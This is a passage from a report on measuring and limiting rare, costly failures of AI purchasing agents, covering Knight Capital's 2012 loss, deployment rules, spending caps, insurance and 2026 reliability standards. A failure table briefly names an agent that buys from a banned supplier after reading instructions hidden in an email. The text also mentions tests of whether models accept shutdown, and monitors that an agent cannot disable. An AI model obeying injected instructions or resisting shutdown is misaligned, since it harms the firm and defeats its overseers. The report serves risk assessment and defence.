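| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short pieces of code | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | Length and repetition of answers | No |
| Bourigault and colleagues | Fixed ordering rules; repeated reviews by language models | Multi-step workflows, but no purchasing agents |
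| Williams and colleagues | Chat replies; coding work with simulated tools | Yes, coding agents |

None of these studies tested a language model that places orders. Jones and colleagues come closest to studying harmful actions, but they used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would accept a change that shut it down, and answering such a question is quite different from carrying out a plan.

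Importance sampling is particularly hard to use when an agent's loss builds up over many steps, because the weight of a long output is the product of the weights of its parts. If the real model and the altered copy differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time), the weight reaches about 17,000. A few such runs would dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work.

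TIS is designed for multi-step processes, but it needs a short description of the situation at each step. In the review experiments, each prompt contained the question, the current answer and the model's confidence, with no record of earlier steps. TIS might suit the Beer Game agents, since their prompts listed current stock and orders, although the number of possible situations is huge. It would not suit the first Vending-Bench agents, because a tester could not reproduce their accumulated mistaken conclusions by starting them from a stock count.

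Deployment simulation can reproduce a long history but checks only what the model does next. Replaying a morning of a purchasing agent's work would reveal an order for 50 times the usual quantity, but not how much a modest error costs a month later, after the supplier and customers have responded. Past sales records can also mislead, because they don't show what customers would have bought if an out-of-stock item had been available.

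Extrapolation also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. To measure what happens when this is only roughly true, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly small increase for such old data. Ordering agents may be more sensitive to a mismatch, because their own decisions determine what they see next. A new model that orders more than the old one will face fuller warehouses and larger deliveries than any in the records, even if the market has not changed. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with live data, which would help with gradual changes.

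The forecast may be wrong even if the distribution stays the same, because extending the line relies on the worst cases being more extreme versions of those already seen. Suppose duplicated sales records appear on one morning in 10,000 and always cause a ruinous order. A test of 1,000 mornings has a 90% chance of including none. The line fitted to ordinary mornings in the earlier example predicts a 0.2% failure probability on the worst morning in 10,000, but the true probability would be 100%. One team of Beer Game students spent more than 20 times as much as any other, which is a real example of a sudden jump if the figures are genuine.

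Forecasting the size of a loss is riskier than forecasting its probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100% but a loss may have no such limit. Suppose one run in 10 costs more than 2,000 and one in 100 costs more than 4,000. If each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2,000 to the cost, the one-in-a-million cost is 12,000. If each tenfold increase doubles the cost, the one-in-a-million cost is 64,000. Both assumptions fit the observed results, and choosing between them would take many more runs.

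A rough forecast can be enough to make a decision if the margin is wide. In the earlier comparison of agents A and B, where a bad run cost an extra 100,000, A was cheaper on average only if it failed in fewer than 0.12% of runs. If a forecast puts A's failure rate at 0.001%, A would still be cheaper if the true rate were 16 times higher. If the forecast were 0.05%, an error of that size could make A more expensive. The wholesaler would also need some reason to believe that the simulator contains the main causes of failure, and extrapolating from the simulator's results can't provide one.

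## Knight Capital and the choice of a deployment rule

Even with a forecast of how often an agent fails, a firm choosing whether to use it has to decide how heavily a rare loss counts against a regular saving, and what will limit the loss if the forecast is wrong. Stockbrokers faced both problems before AI agents existed, because ordinary trading software can also place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release ran for 45 minutes.

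### The faulty release

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating its router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

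When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth. That function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

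More testing of the new code would probably not have prevented the Knight Capital failure, because the code worked on every server that had it. A purchasing agent could likewise pass all its tests and still fail because someone left one warehouse on an old set of instructions.

### The loss and Knight's capital

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) lists equity of $1,497 million and cash of $365 million a month before the failure. The loss was about 31% of the equity and more than all the cash. Knight had earned only $59 million before tax in the first half of the year, so at that pace it would have needed almost four years to earn the money back. (Knight first put the loss at $440 million. Knight Capital later reported $461.1 million, including related costs.)

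Knight nearly collapsed with two thirds of its capital left. In a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the company reported fewer orders, pressure on its liquidity and "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue. Five days after the failure, it sold investors $400 million of preferred stock that they could convert into about 73% of its shares. Customers and lenders may leave long before the capital runs out, so a firm that wants to survive has to set its loss limit well below its total capital.

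### The market-access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, and Knight had been subject to it since July 2011. The market-access rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls designed to:

- reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set total of credit or capital
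- reject orders of unreasonable price or size, whether the excess comes from one order or from many in a short time
- reject orders that look like duplicates

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Knight had some limits but did not enforce the one on the account that collected the unwanted shares. That limit was $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the router, and Knight's final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

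Brokers still break the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that set limits too high for their business, failed to reverse temporary increases, or relied on separate controls without considering their combined effect.

The rule is a useful precedent for AI agents because it limits what a failure can cost without relying on an estimate of how often the software fails. The comparison is imperfect because Power Peg was ordinary software with a fixed fault, whereas a language model may fail on a morning much like others it handled well. Purchasing is also slower than share trading, so a wholesaler may have hours to cancel a bad order.

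### Four deployment rules

Suppose the food wholesaler's agent saves $20 on each order, but a failure costs $2 million.

break-even failure rate = saving per order ÷ cost of a failure = 20 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less often than the break-even rate of one in 100,000 orders, the wholesaler needs about 300,000 orders without a failure. At 50 orders a day, that would take more than 16 years.

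Let X be the agent's yearly cost minus the cost of the buyers it would replace, so that a negative X is a saving. The wholesaler could use any of these rules, alone or together:

| Rule | Deploy the agent only if |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | E[X] < 0 |
| Expected cost plus weighted CVaR | E[X] + λ × CVaR(X) < 0 |
| Ceiling on a stated loss | P(X > L) ≤ δ |
| Absolute ban | the agent has no means of doing anything on the banned list |

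E[X] is the expected value of X, and CVaR(X) is its average over the worst 5% of years. The firm chooses λ, the extra weight it gives to those years. It also chooses L, the loss it wants to avoid, and δ, the highest probability of that loss it will accept. In this example, λ is 0.2, L is $1 million and δ is 1%.

The wholesaler places 18,250 orders a year and saves $365,000 on them, not counting losses from failures. The next table assumes that failures are independent and that human buyers never make a $2 million mistake.

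| Agent's failure rate | Expected yearly result | Average of the worst 5% of years | Chance of losing over $1 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 orders | $365,000 loss | $3.9 million loss | 31% |
| 1 in 200,000 orders | $182,500 gain | $1.8 million loss | 8.7% |
| 1 in 4 million orders | $355,875 gain | $182,500 gain | 0.5% |

All three numerical rules reject the agent that fails once in 50,000 orders and accept the one that fails once in 4 million. They give different results for the agent in the middle row. It passes the expected-cost rule because its expected cost is lower than the buyers', but it fails the other two. Adding 0.2 × $1.8 million for the tail turns its expected gain into a cost of about $177,000, and its chance of a large loss is more than eight times the permitted level.

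These verdicts depend on numbers the firm has to choose. If λ were below about 0.1, the weighted rule would accept the middle agent. To meet the 1% ceiling, an agent would have to fail less than about once in 1.8 million orders. Proving that with clean orders alone would take the wholesaler about 300 years.

The weighted rule can also miss failures that are rarer than its tail share. In the last row of the table, the worst 5% of years have an average gain, even though a few of them include a $2 million failure.

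CVaR can also serve as a limit instead of an added cost. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a more general measure that gives greater weight to worse outcomes within the tail:

tail-weighted cost = ∫ σ(u) × q(u) du ≤ budget

Here q(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes does not exceed, and σ(u) is its weight. The integral covers only the tail, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give CVaR. All steps of a task share one budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. A wholesaler could use the same idea to make its agent more cautious after a morning of unusually large orders.

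A ban does not depend on a failure rate. If the wholesaler forbids purchases from unapproved suppliers, an agent passes if the ordering software rejects every such purchase, but an instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough on its own. A ban covers only the actions it lists, so this one would not stop a $2 million order of lettuce from an approved supplier.

### The case for lowest expected cost

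A large firm can absorb independent losses. Suppose a chain runs the middle agent in 1,000 stores, each as busy as the wholesaler. It would expect about 91 failures a year, with a standard deviation of about 10, and an overall gain of $182.5 million. It would lose money only if there were twice as many failures as expected, which is practically impossible if failures are independent. The agent would therefore pass all three numerical rules for the chain as a whole. If the chain applied the 1% ceiling to each store separately, it would reject the agent and give up the expected gain.

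People also make rare, costly mistakes, such as the Beer Game students' largest losses and the Knight technician's missed server. If the wholesaler's buyers make a $2 million mistake once in 100,000 orders, the agent's break-even rate doubles to one in 50,000. The buyers would also have a 17% chance of such a loss each year, so they too would exceed the 1% ceiling. A firm that holds an agent to a stricter standard than it applies to its staff may have more disasters.

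Demanding proof also has a financial cost. An agent that fails once in 200,000 orders has half the acceptable failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 orders without a failure. The wholesaler would probably reject it, and would give up about $3 million in expected gains over the 16 years of waiting.

### The case for limiting the tail

An agent that saves money on average can still bankrupt the firm that uses it. Suppose the wholesaler has $1.5 million of capital and pays out its savings each year. With the middle agent, it has a 60% chance of at least one $2 million failure within ten years, which would bankrupt it. A hundred such wholesalers would gain money on average, but most would close within the ten years.

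Bankruptcy also limits the owners' loss to their $1.5 million, so for them the agent breaks even at one failure in about 75,000 orders. Suppliers and lenders bear the rest of the loss. Knight's failure also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some of them paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

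Some harm cannot be undone. A wholesaler can sell excess stock at a discount, but money does not restore the health of someone permanently injured by contaminated food. The firm can include a dollar figure for the injury in its expected cost, but the injured person never agreed to accept money for it. A ban suits such cases better, provided the firm can enforce it.

A shared cause can remove most of the benefit of size. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Even a weak link between sites matters. If every pair of sites has a correlation of ρ between their losses, then:

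equivalent number of independent sites = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 stores and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the chain gets as much protection from averaging as it would from 91 independent stores. With a correlation of 0.1, it gets as much as it would from 10. Adding more stores hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent stores can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A chain that runs one model with one prompt everywhere should expect some correlation. Human buyers are unlikely to misread the same data feed in the same way on the same morning, although they share biases too.

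Estimates of rare failures are also unreliable, as the forecasts by Jones and colleagues showed. Suppose the wholesaler's best guess is one failure in 200,000 orders, but the true rate is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of those two rates is about one in 40,000, which is worse than break-even, so the wholesaler would also reject the agent under the expected-cost rule. Unreliable estimates are therefore mainly a reason to average over the plausible rates instead of relying on a single best guess, and a firm can do that without adopting a tail rule.

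The objections about ruin and shared causes are harder to answer. Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is sensible when the worst plausible total loss across all sites that could fail together is small compared with the firm's capital. Knight did not meet that condition, even though it was a large firm by most measures.

### Capping the loss

A cap can make that condition true. If a guardrail limits the cost of any failure to $50,000, the agent breaks even at one failure in 2,500 orders. The wholesaler then needs only 7,500 orders without a failure to show that the agent is good enough, and it can collect them in five months. Besides reducing the damage, the cap lets the firm verify that the failure rate is low enough, which it could never do otherwise.

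Limiting the size of each order does not cap the total loss. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on individual orders would have stopped few if any of them. Fifty orders of $50,000 in one day would cost the wholesaler $2.5 million. The wholesaler therefore also needs a limit on the daily total, and a chain needs one across all its stores, because 1,000 stores capped at $50,000 each could still lose $50 million at once.

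The cap also has to cover the right cases. Knight's router limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price. That limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders that caused the loss were of this kind.

Some losses do not pass through the ordering system, such as a factory stoppage after the agent orders too little, or a costly promise to a customer. Caps can also block good orders when demand surges, as the Beer Game spending cap could. Many proposals pair a cap with human approval because a real wholesaler would sometimes need to exceed its cap.

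### Human approval of large orders

FINRA describes two kinds of control that a wholesaler could copy. A hard block rejects an order outright. A soft block holds it until an employee, following written steps, reviews it and records the reason for releasing it. A supervisor then checks whether the reasons were good enough. The wholesaler might use a soft block for orders above $50,000 and a hard block for those above $500,000.

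The value of a review depends on how many failures the reviewer catches:

failures that get through = agent's failure rate × (1 − share caught)

Excluding the cost of the reviews, the agent breaks even at one failure in 5,000 orders if the reviewer catches 95% of the $2 million failures, and at one in 50,000 if the reviewer catches only half.

Knight's experience suggests that a high catch rate is hard to sustain. From about 8 a.m. on the day of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees did not usually read them when they arrived.

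Senior employees saw the unwanted positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop the orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

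This is one morning at one firm, and it involved an emergency instead of routine approvals, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. But it shows that a warning is of little use to people who aren't expecting it or haven't rehearsed a response. The same could happen with purchase approvals. Suppose the agent makes one $2 million mistake in 200,000 orders, and the wholesaler reviews the largest 2%. Even if every such mistake falls in that 2%, the reviewer will see only about one per 4,000 orders reviewed, or one every 11 years. After thousands of correct orders, it would be natural for the reviewer to start approving them by habit.

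TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that human approval of agents' actions is common but not always advisable. A firm can test how well human approval works by adding known bad orders to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 59 out of 59, the firm can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of mistakes like those. Some of the test orders must look reasonable individually, and it must be impossible to send any of them to a real supplier.

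For ordinary purchasing losses, a hard limit on total spending and a tested review of large orders together remove much of the conflict between the four rules. They help much less when small mistakes build up slowly or when a loss begins with the agent failing to order. In those cases, the firm still has to decide how much risk to keep and how much to pass to someone else.

### What the supplier pays

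Under the standard cap on a software supplier's liability, a wholesaler that pays $60,000 a year for its agent could recover at most 3% of a $2 million loss, so the agent's break-even rate barely changes.

Foley & Lardner recommend negotiating a more realistic cap, with exceptions to the usual exclusion of consequential damages. They also suggest an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, for claims by third parties. This would help if spoiled food made a customer ill and the customer sued, but it would not pay for the wholesaler's own unsold stock.

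A higher cap would cost the supplier money. Suppose it agrees to pay up to $600,000 for each failure. If the agent fails once in 200,000 orders, the supplier should expect to pay this wholesaler about $55,000 a year, nearly as much as the subscription. A supplier with 1,000 such customers would owe $600 million if one faulty update caused a failure at each of them, and it might go bankrupt before paying. Customers could therefore rely on the promise least for shared failures, which they would most want it to cover.

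It may also be hard to show who caused the loss. Foley & Lardner point out that the fault could lie in the model, the data, the configuration or the lack of oversight, and that each may involve a different party. They recommend stating in the contract who checks the data, who pays if the manual override is unavailable, and what records of the agent's decisions the supplier must provide. These terms cost less than a high liability cap, and without them the wholesaler might be unable to claim even the $60,000.

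### Insurance in 2026

Until recently, insurers often covered losses involving AI because their policies did not mention it, but Lyons reports that this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them, all for general liability insurance. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another is limited to personal and advertising injury, and the third to harm from products or completed work.

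These exclusions would matter if an agent bought contaminated food and a customer sued. They matter less for over-ordering, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people and would not normally have paid for the firm's own unsold stock. By July, insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but it was too early to know how many policies would include them.

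Insurance cover for AI is so far inconsistent. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, where policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

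The cyber insurer Coalition has also introduced policy additions that confirm and expand its cover for AI (Insurance Journal, *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy written for businesses that use agents, on sale from January 1, 2027. The policy can cover money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

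A wholesaler should read the wording of such a policy closely. If its agent exceeds a spending limit, the loss seems to fit the description. But if the agent has full authority to order lettuce and orders far too much, no one has manipulated it and no control has failed. The policy also covers incidents in which an AI tool produces "inaccurate or unsafe outputs", but it isn't clear that this covers the cost of spoiled lettuce.

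Insurers have little loss history to set prices from. Before expenses and profit, a fair premium is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure. If one order in 200,000 causes a $2 million loss, the fair premium is $10 an order. If the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 to $100.

Records from many customers would narrow that range quickly. If 1,000 wholesalers used the same agent for a year without a failure, their 18 million orders would put the fair premium below about 33 cents. This estimate holds only if failures are independent and the agent does not change. If the agents shared a fault, a year without claims might mean only that nothing had triggered it yet, and the insurer could later face $2 billion of claims at once. An insurer has the same reasons as Knight to limit its total exposure, so it may refuse to offer high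 coverage limits even when the expected cost looks small.

The wholesaler's choice of rule would be simpler if it could buy insurance against the $2 million failure. At a premium of $15 an order, it would still keep $5 of its $20 saving. At $25, it would do better to keep its human buyers, unless it had good reason to think the insurer was overestimating the risk.

Insured firms may also try to lower their premiums dishonestly. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyzes a theoretical contract that charges a fee for each risky action. A firm could name a reliable model in the contract and run a worse one, or spread its orders among related companies so that each appears to carry little risk. If the contract treats each failed instruction as a safe outcome and charges nothing for it, a firm could also gain from using a model that often produces unusable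 instructions. In one set of Chen's tests, about 36% of the instructions from the model Kimi K2.5 were invalid.

Suppose the fee for an order averages $5, the order is worth $3 to the firm, and a failed instruction costs the firm $1 in delay. The firm gains 5 − 3 − 1 = $1 each time the model fails to place the order. Chen proposes sending failed instructions to a person and charging the firm for each one. In this case, a charge of at least $1 removes the firm's incentive to let the model fail. Chen also proposes charging related companies on their combined risk, and proves that suitable penalties make reporting the model honestly at least as profitable as lying about it. The combined charge works only if the insurer can tell which companies are related.

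## Proposed standards for testing and monitoring agents

Insurers, buyers and regulators could compare agents more easily if firms defined and recorded failures in the same way. Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2026. They describe the evidence a firm should collect, but mostly leave each firm to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### A reliability program for a purchasing agent

The broadest proposal adapts methods that engineers already use for machines. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines a failure, specifies the operational envelope and documents the evidence. The claim "This agent is 99.9% reliable" does none of these. The food wholesaler could instead claim that fewer than one in 1,000 orders for listed products from approved suppliers causes a loss above $500, and cite as evidence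 that it has seen no such loss in 3,000 orders since it last changed the agent.

Pan and colleagues count unacceptable actions as failures, even when the result is good. An agent that buys the right quantity from a banned supplier has failed, while one that finds contradictory stock records and asks a buyer for help has succeeded. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems too strict for routine orders, especially since they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Invalid reasoning can still be a useful warning, because if an answer was right only because two misread figures cancelled out, similar errors may not cancel out next time.

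The next step is a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a system can go wrong and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: failures in a component such as the model or its data, failures in the agent's decision loop, actions outside the agent's authority, and failures in the network of agents or its governance. This table applies their levels to the wholesaler.

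| Failure | Level | Likely cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders pallets instead of cases | Component | A supplier changes its price list | Unusually high order value | Unit check; limit on order value |
| Stops ordering a product | Component | The software reads a missing sales record as zero | Low stock and no open order | Minimum-stock alarm |
| Reorders a late shipment | Decision loop | An outdated delivery record | Two open orders for one product | Duplicate check; question to the supplier |
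| Sends one order many times | Decision loop | The supplier's website times out | Identical requests | Limit on retries |
| Buys from a banned supplier | Conduct | Instructions hidden in an email | A new payee | List of approved suppliers in the ordering software |
| Misses a product recall | Network | One agent's summary to another omits it | The summary and the notice disagree | Pass on the original notice |
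| Over-orders in every store | Network | A faulty data feed that all stores share | Orders rise everywhere at once | Daily limit across the chain |

The second row is an addition to Pan and colleagues' table, which lists 12 kinds of failure but has no separate entry for failing to act. An agent that fails to act can leave a wholesaler out of stock.

To compare risks, they suggest a simple measure:

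risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Like the Princeton safety score, this average can hide rare disasters. Pan and colleagues recognize that most of an agent's failures may be harmless while a few are catastrophic, so the wholesaler should assess its costliest failures separately.

### Stress tests, monitoring and fixes

Ordinary tests may rarely include the conditions that cause the worst failures, so engineers create those conditions deliberately. A wholesaler could test its agent on a year of past mornings in a single day, add duplicate sales records, or cut the connection to a supplier halfway through an order.

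A firm can use the failure rate from a stress test as a forecast only after weighting it by how often the test conditions occur in real use.

Once the agent is in use, Pan and colleagues want every order, payment or message to pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. Fixed rules at the checkpoint would block clearly forbidden actions. A second monitor would look for sequences of actions that seem ordinary individually but do not fit the agent's task. This monitor could help with losses that build up from many reasonable-looking orders, as with the safety-stock cuts in Foley & Lardner's factory example, but would be harder to build than a spending limit.

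They also add two dimensions to the Princeton researchers' four. Recoverability is how quickly a firm can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether it can audit and constrain the agent over time. Fast detection is especially valuable in purchasing. If a supplier accepts cancellations until 4 p.m., a mistaken order may cost the wholesaler nothing if it notices before then, but after that it could receive enough unwanted stock to fill a warehouse.

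After each incident, the firm records what happened, finds the cause, makes a fix and compares the failure rate before and after. The comparison is difficult when there are few failures. Suppose bad orders fall from 10 in 5,000 to 4 in the next 5,000. If the fix had no effect, a rise or fall at least that large would occur about 18% of the time.

A fix is also a change to the agent, so some earlier test results may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, and retesting whatever it affects. For the wholesaler, that might mean:

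| Change | Evidence the wholesaler has to replace |
|---|---|
| New model or general prompt | All evidence about the agent's decisions |
| Permission to pay suppliers | Evidence about the worst loss the agent can cause |
| Higher spending limit | Evidence about the size of losses |
| Fresh fish added to a range of dry goods | None for dry goods, but fish needs its own tests |
| New file format from one supplier | Evidence about orders from that supplier |

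Tests of a guardrail can remain valid when the model changes. Ordinary software that rejects every order above $50,000 will do so whichever model sends the order. This is another advantage of controls outside the model, because the firm does not have to retest them every few months.

### Why incident counts need exposure

Calculating a failure rate requires counting the opportunities to fail, which engineers call exposure. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) of self-driving cars on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019.

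| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Adjusted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in under 100,000 miles, so its rate was seven times Waymo's.

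The slopes come from a model of each company's monthly count:

expected disengagements = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the slope. Waymo's slope of −0.021 means its rate fell by about 2% a month.

That fall may not reflect real improvement, because the slope is uncertain. Its ordinary standard error is 0.011, which puts the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. But this error assumes a Poisson model, in which the variance of each month's count equals its expected value, and Waymo's counts had about twice that variance (overdispersion). To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiply the error by the square root of 2.03, which gives 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the data are compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to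 a 1% monthly rise.

They conclude that the honest course for Waymo is to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the adjustment. The adjustment does not explain the extra variation, which could come from clusters of bad months, fleet changes or different routes.

A wholesaler could easily misread its own records if it counts incidents without considering how many orders its agent placed. If the agent places three bad orders out of 1,500 in January and six out of 6,000 in December, incidents have doubled but the rate has halved.

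Pan and colleagues suggest replacing mileage with hours of work or tool calls. Neither is ideal for an ordering agent, because an agent that made more tool calls per order would appear safer without buying any better. An agent could also inflate a count of orders by splitting one order into ten. A better measure would be the number of decisions the business requires, such as one per product each morning. The agent cannot inflate that number, which also includes mornings when it should have ordered but did not. The wholesaler could also track losses per dollar of purchases, though over-ordering would inflate the purchase total.

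The choice of which incidents to count also matters, because counts of disengagements leave out hazards that no one responded to. If the wholesaler counts how often buyers correct the agent, the count will fall when the agent improves or when the buyers stop checking carefully.

According to Pan and colleagues, no repository yet records both agent failures in real use and exposure. Existing incident registries can help a firm find likely causes but not estimate failure rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), held a workshop on incidents in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Shared reports would be much more useful to insurers if they included the number of decisions as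 well as failures.

### NIST's voluntary frameworks

NIST began a program specifically for agents on February 17, 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and research agent security and identity. The announcement places no legal duties on firms that use agents and sets no maximum failure rate.

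So far the work has focused on security and identity. Many organizations responded to NIST's request for information on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes their most common requests, which included fixed rules enforced by software, monitoring that can undo actions, human oversight that increases with risk, and standardized evaluation. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity. Better identity checks could help a supplier confirm that an order came from the wholesaler's agent, but they would not show whether the quantity was sensible.

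NIST's draft framework for testing AI, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to ordering mistakes. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organization states its objectives, builds an assessment to match them, runs it and examines the evidence. If the wholesaler's objective were to avoid losing more than $50,000 in a month, one test might simulate a month in which its largest supplier goes bankrupt.

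ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organizations would build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". That flexibility makes the framework usable for purchasing, but it requires the wholesaler to choose its own pass mark. Two wholesalers could both follow the method and produce results that an insurer cannot compare.

Public comment on the draft, NIST AI 200-2, closed on October 6, 2026. NIST has also outlined a separate standard for AI testing and does not expect it to prescribe specific methods.

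Voluntary standards can become requirements indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement requirements and the actions of financial supervisors. For example, a supermarket chain could refuse to buy from wholesalers whose agents have not passed a particular test.

### A reliability profile for each agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more standardized document for banks, a profile of each agent that describes what it is allowed to do and how well the firm has tested it. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, not a regulation.

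The profile covers an agent as one firm has set it up, because the same model is riskier with access to a bank account than with permission only to read files. Hsu and colleagues include procurement among 52 possible uses in financial firms, and they think other industries could adapt the method. A profile for the wholesaler might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Orders without approval; software blocks anything outside its limits |
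| Setting | Daily restocking of dry goods from approved suppliers |
| Permitted actions | Read records, calculate quantities, send orders that it can still cancel |
| Prohibited actions | Pay suppliers, sign long-term contracts, change its own permissions |
| Controls | $50,000 daily limit, duplicate check, complete log |
| Expiry | One month, or sooner after a material change |

Before testing, the firm sets minimum results, called floors. Failing any floor blocks the profile, however good the average performance is. In Hsu and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the floors include a requirement that the agent attempt no catastrophic action and a minimum score for recognizing requests outside its permitted work. Hsu and colleagues do not give a number for that score.

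A firm that sets reliability floors in advance can't lower them after it sees the results, but it could still choose an easy floor or run too few tests. A useful floor therefore has to specify both the number of test runs and the number of failures allowed.

The profile also shows how strong the evidence is. At Level 1, the firm describes the agent and its controls without running any tests. At Level 2, the firm runs its own tests, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs them. Each of the four main parts (autonomy, setting, actions and controls) has a level, and the lowest of these is the profile's overall level. If an assessor verifies everything except the controls, which the firm tested itself, the profile is Level 2. This rule prevents a firm from using thorough tests of the agent's actions to distract from a poorly tested spending limit.

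Human approval gets similar scrutiny. If the logs show that reviewers approve proposals by reflex, the profile classifies the agent as more autonomous than it is under company policy. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch mistakes inserted as a test. These measures still need calibration, because a buyer may approve an order quickly out of carelessness or because the order is obviously correct.

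Firms that create many agents on one platform would also need a profile for the platform. If the platform failed to enforce one of its limits, every profile that relies on that limit would become void. This rule would be useful for a chain whose 1,000 stores share one ordering system, because separate store profiles would not show that all the stores could fail together.

The short expiry period makes rare failures even harder to measure in live use, since the wholesaler places only about 1,500 orders in a month. Hsu and colleagues also leave open which of the profile's measures best predict real incidents, so a good profile may not mean fewer costly mistakes.

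### A checklist for firms

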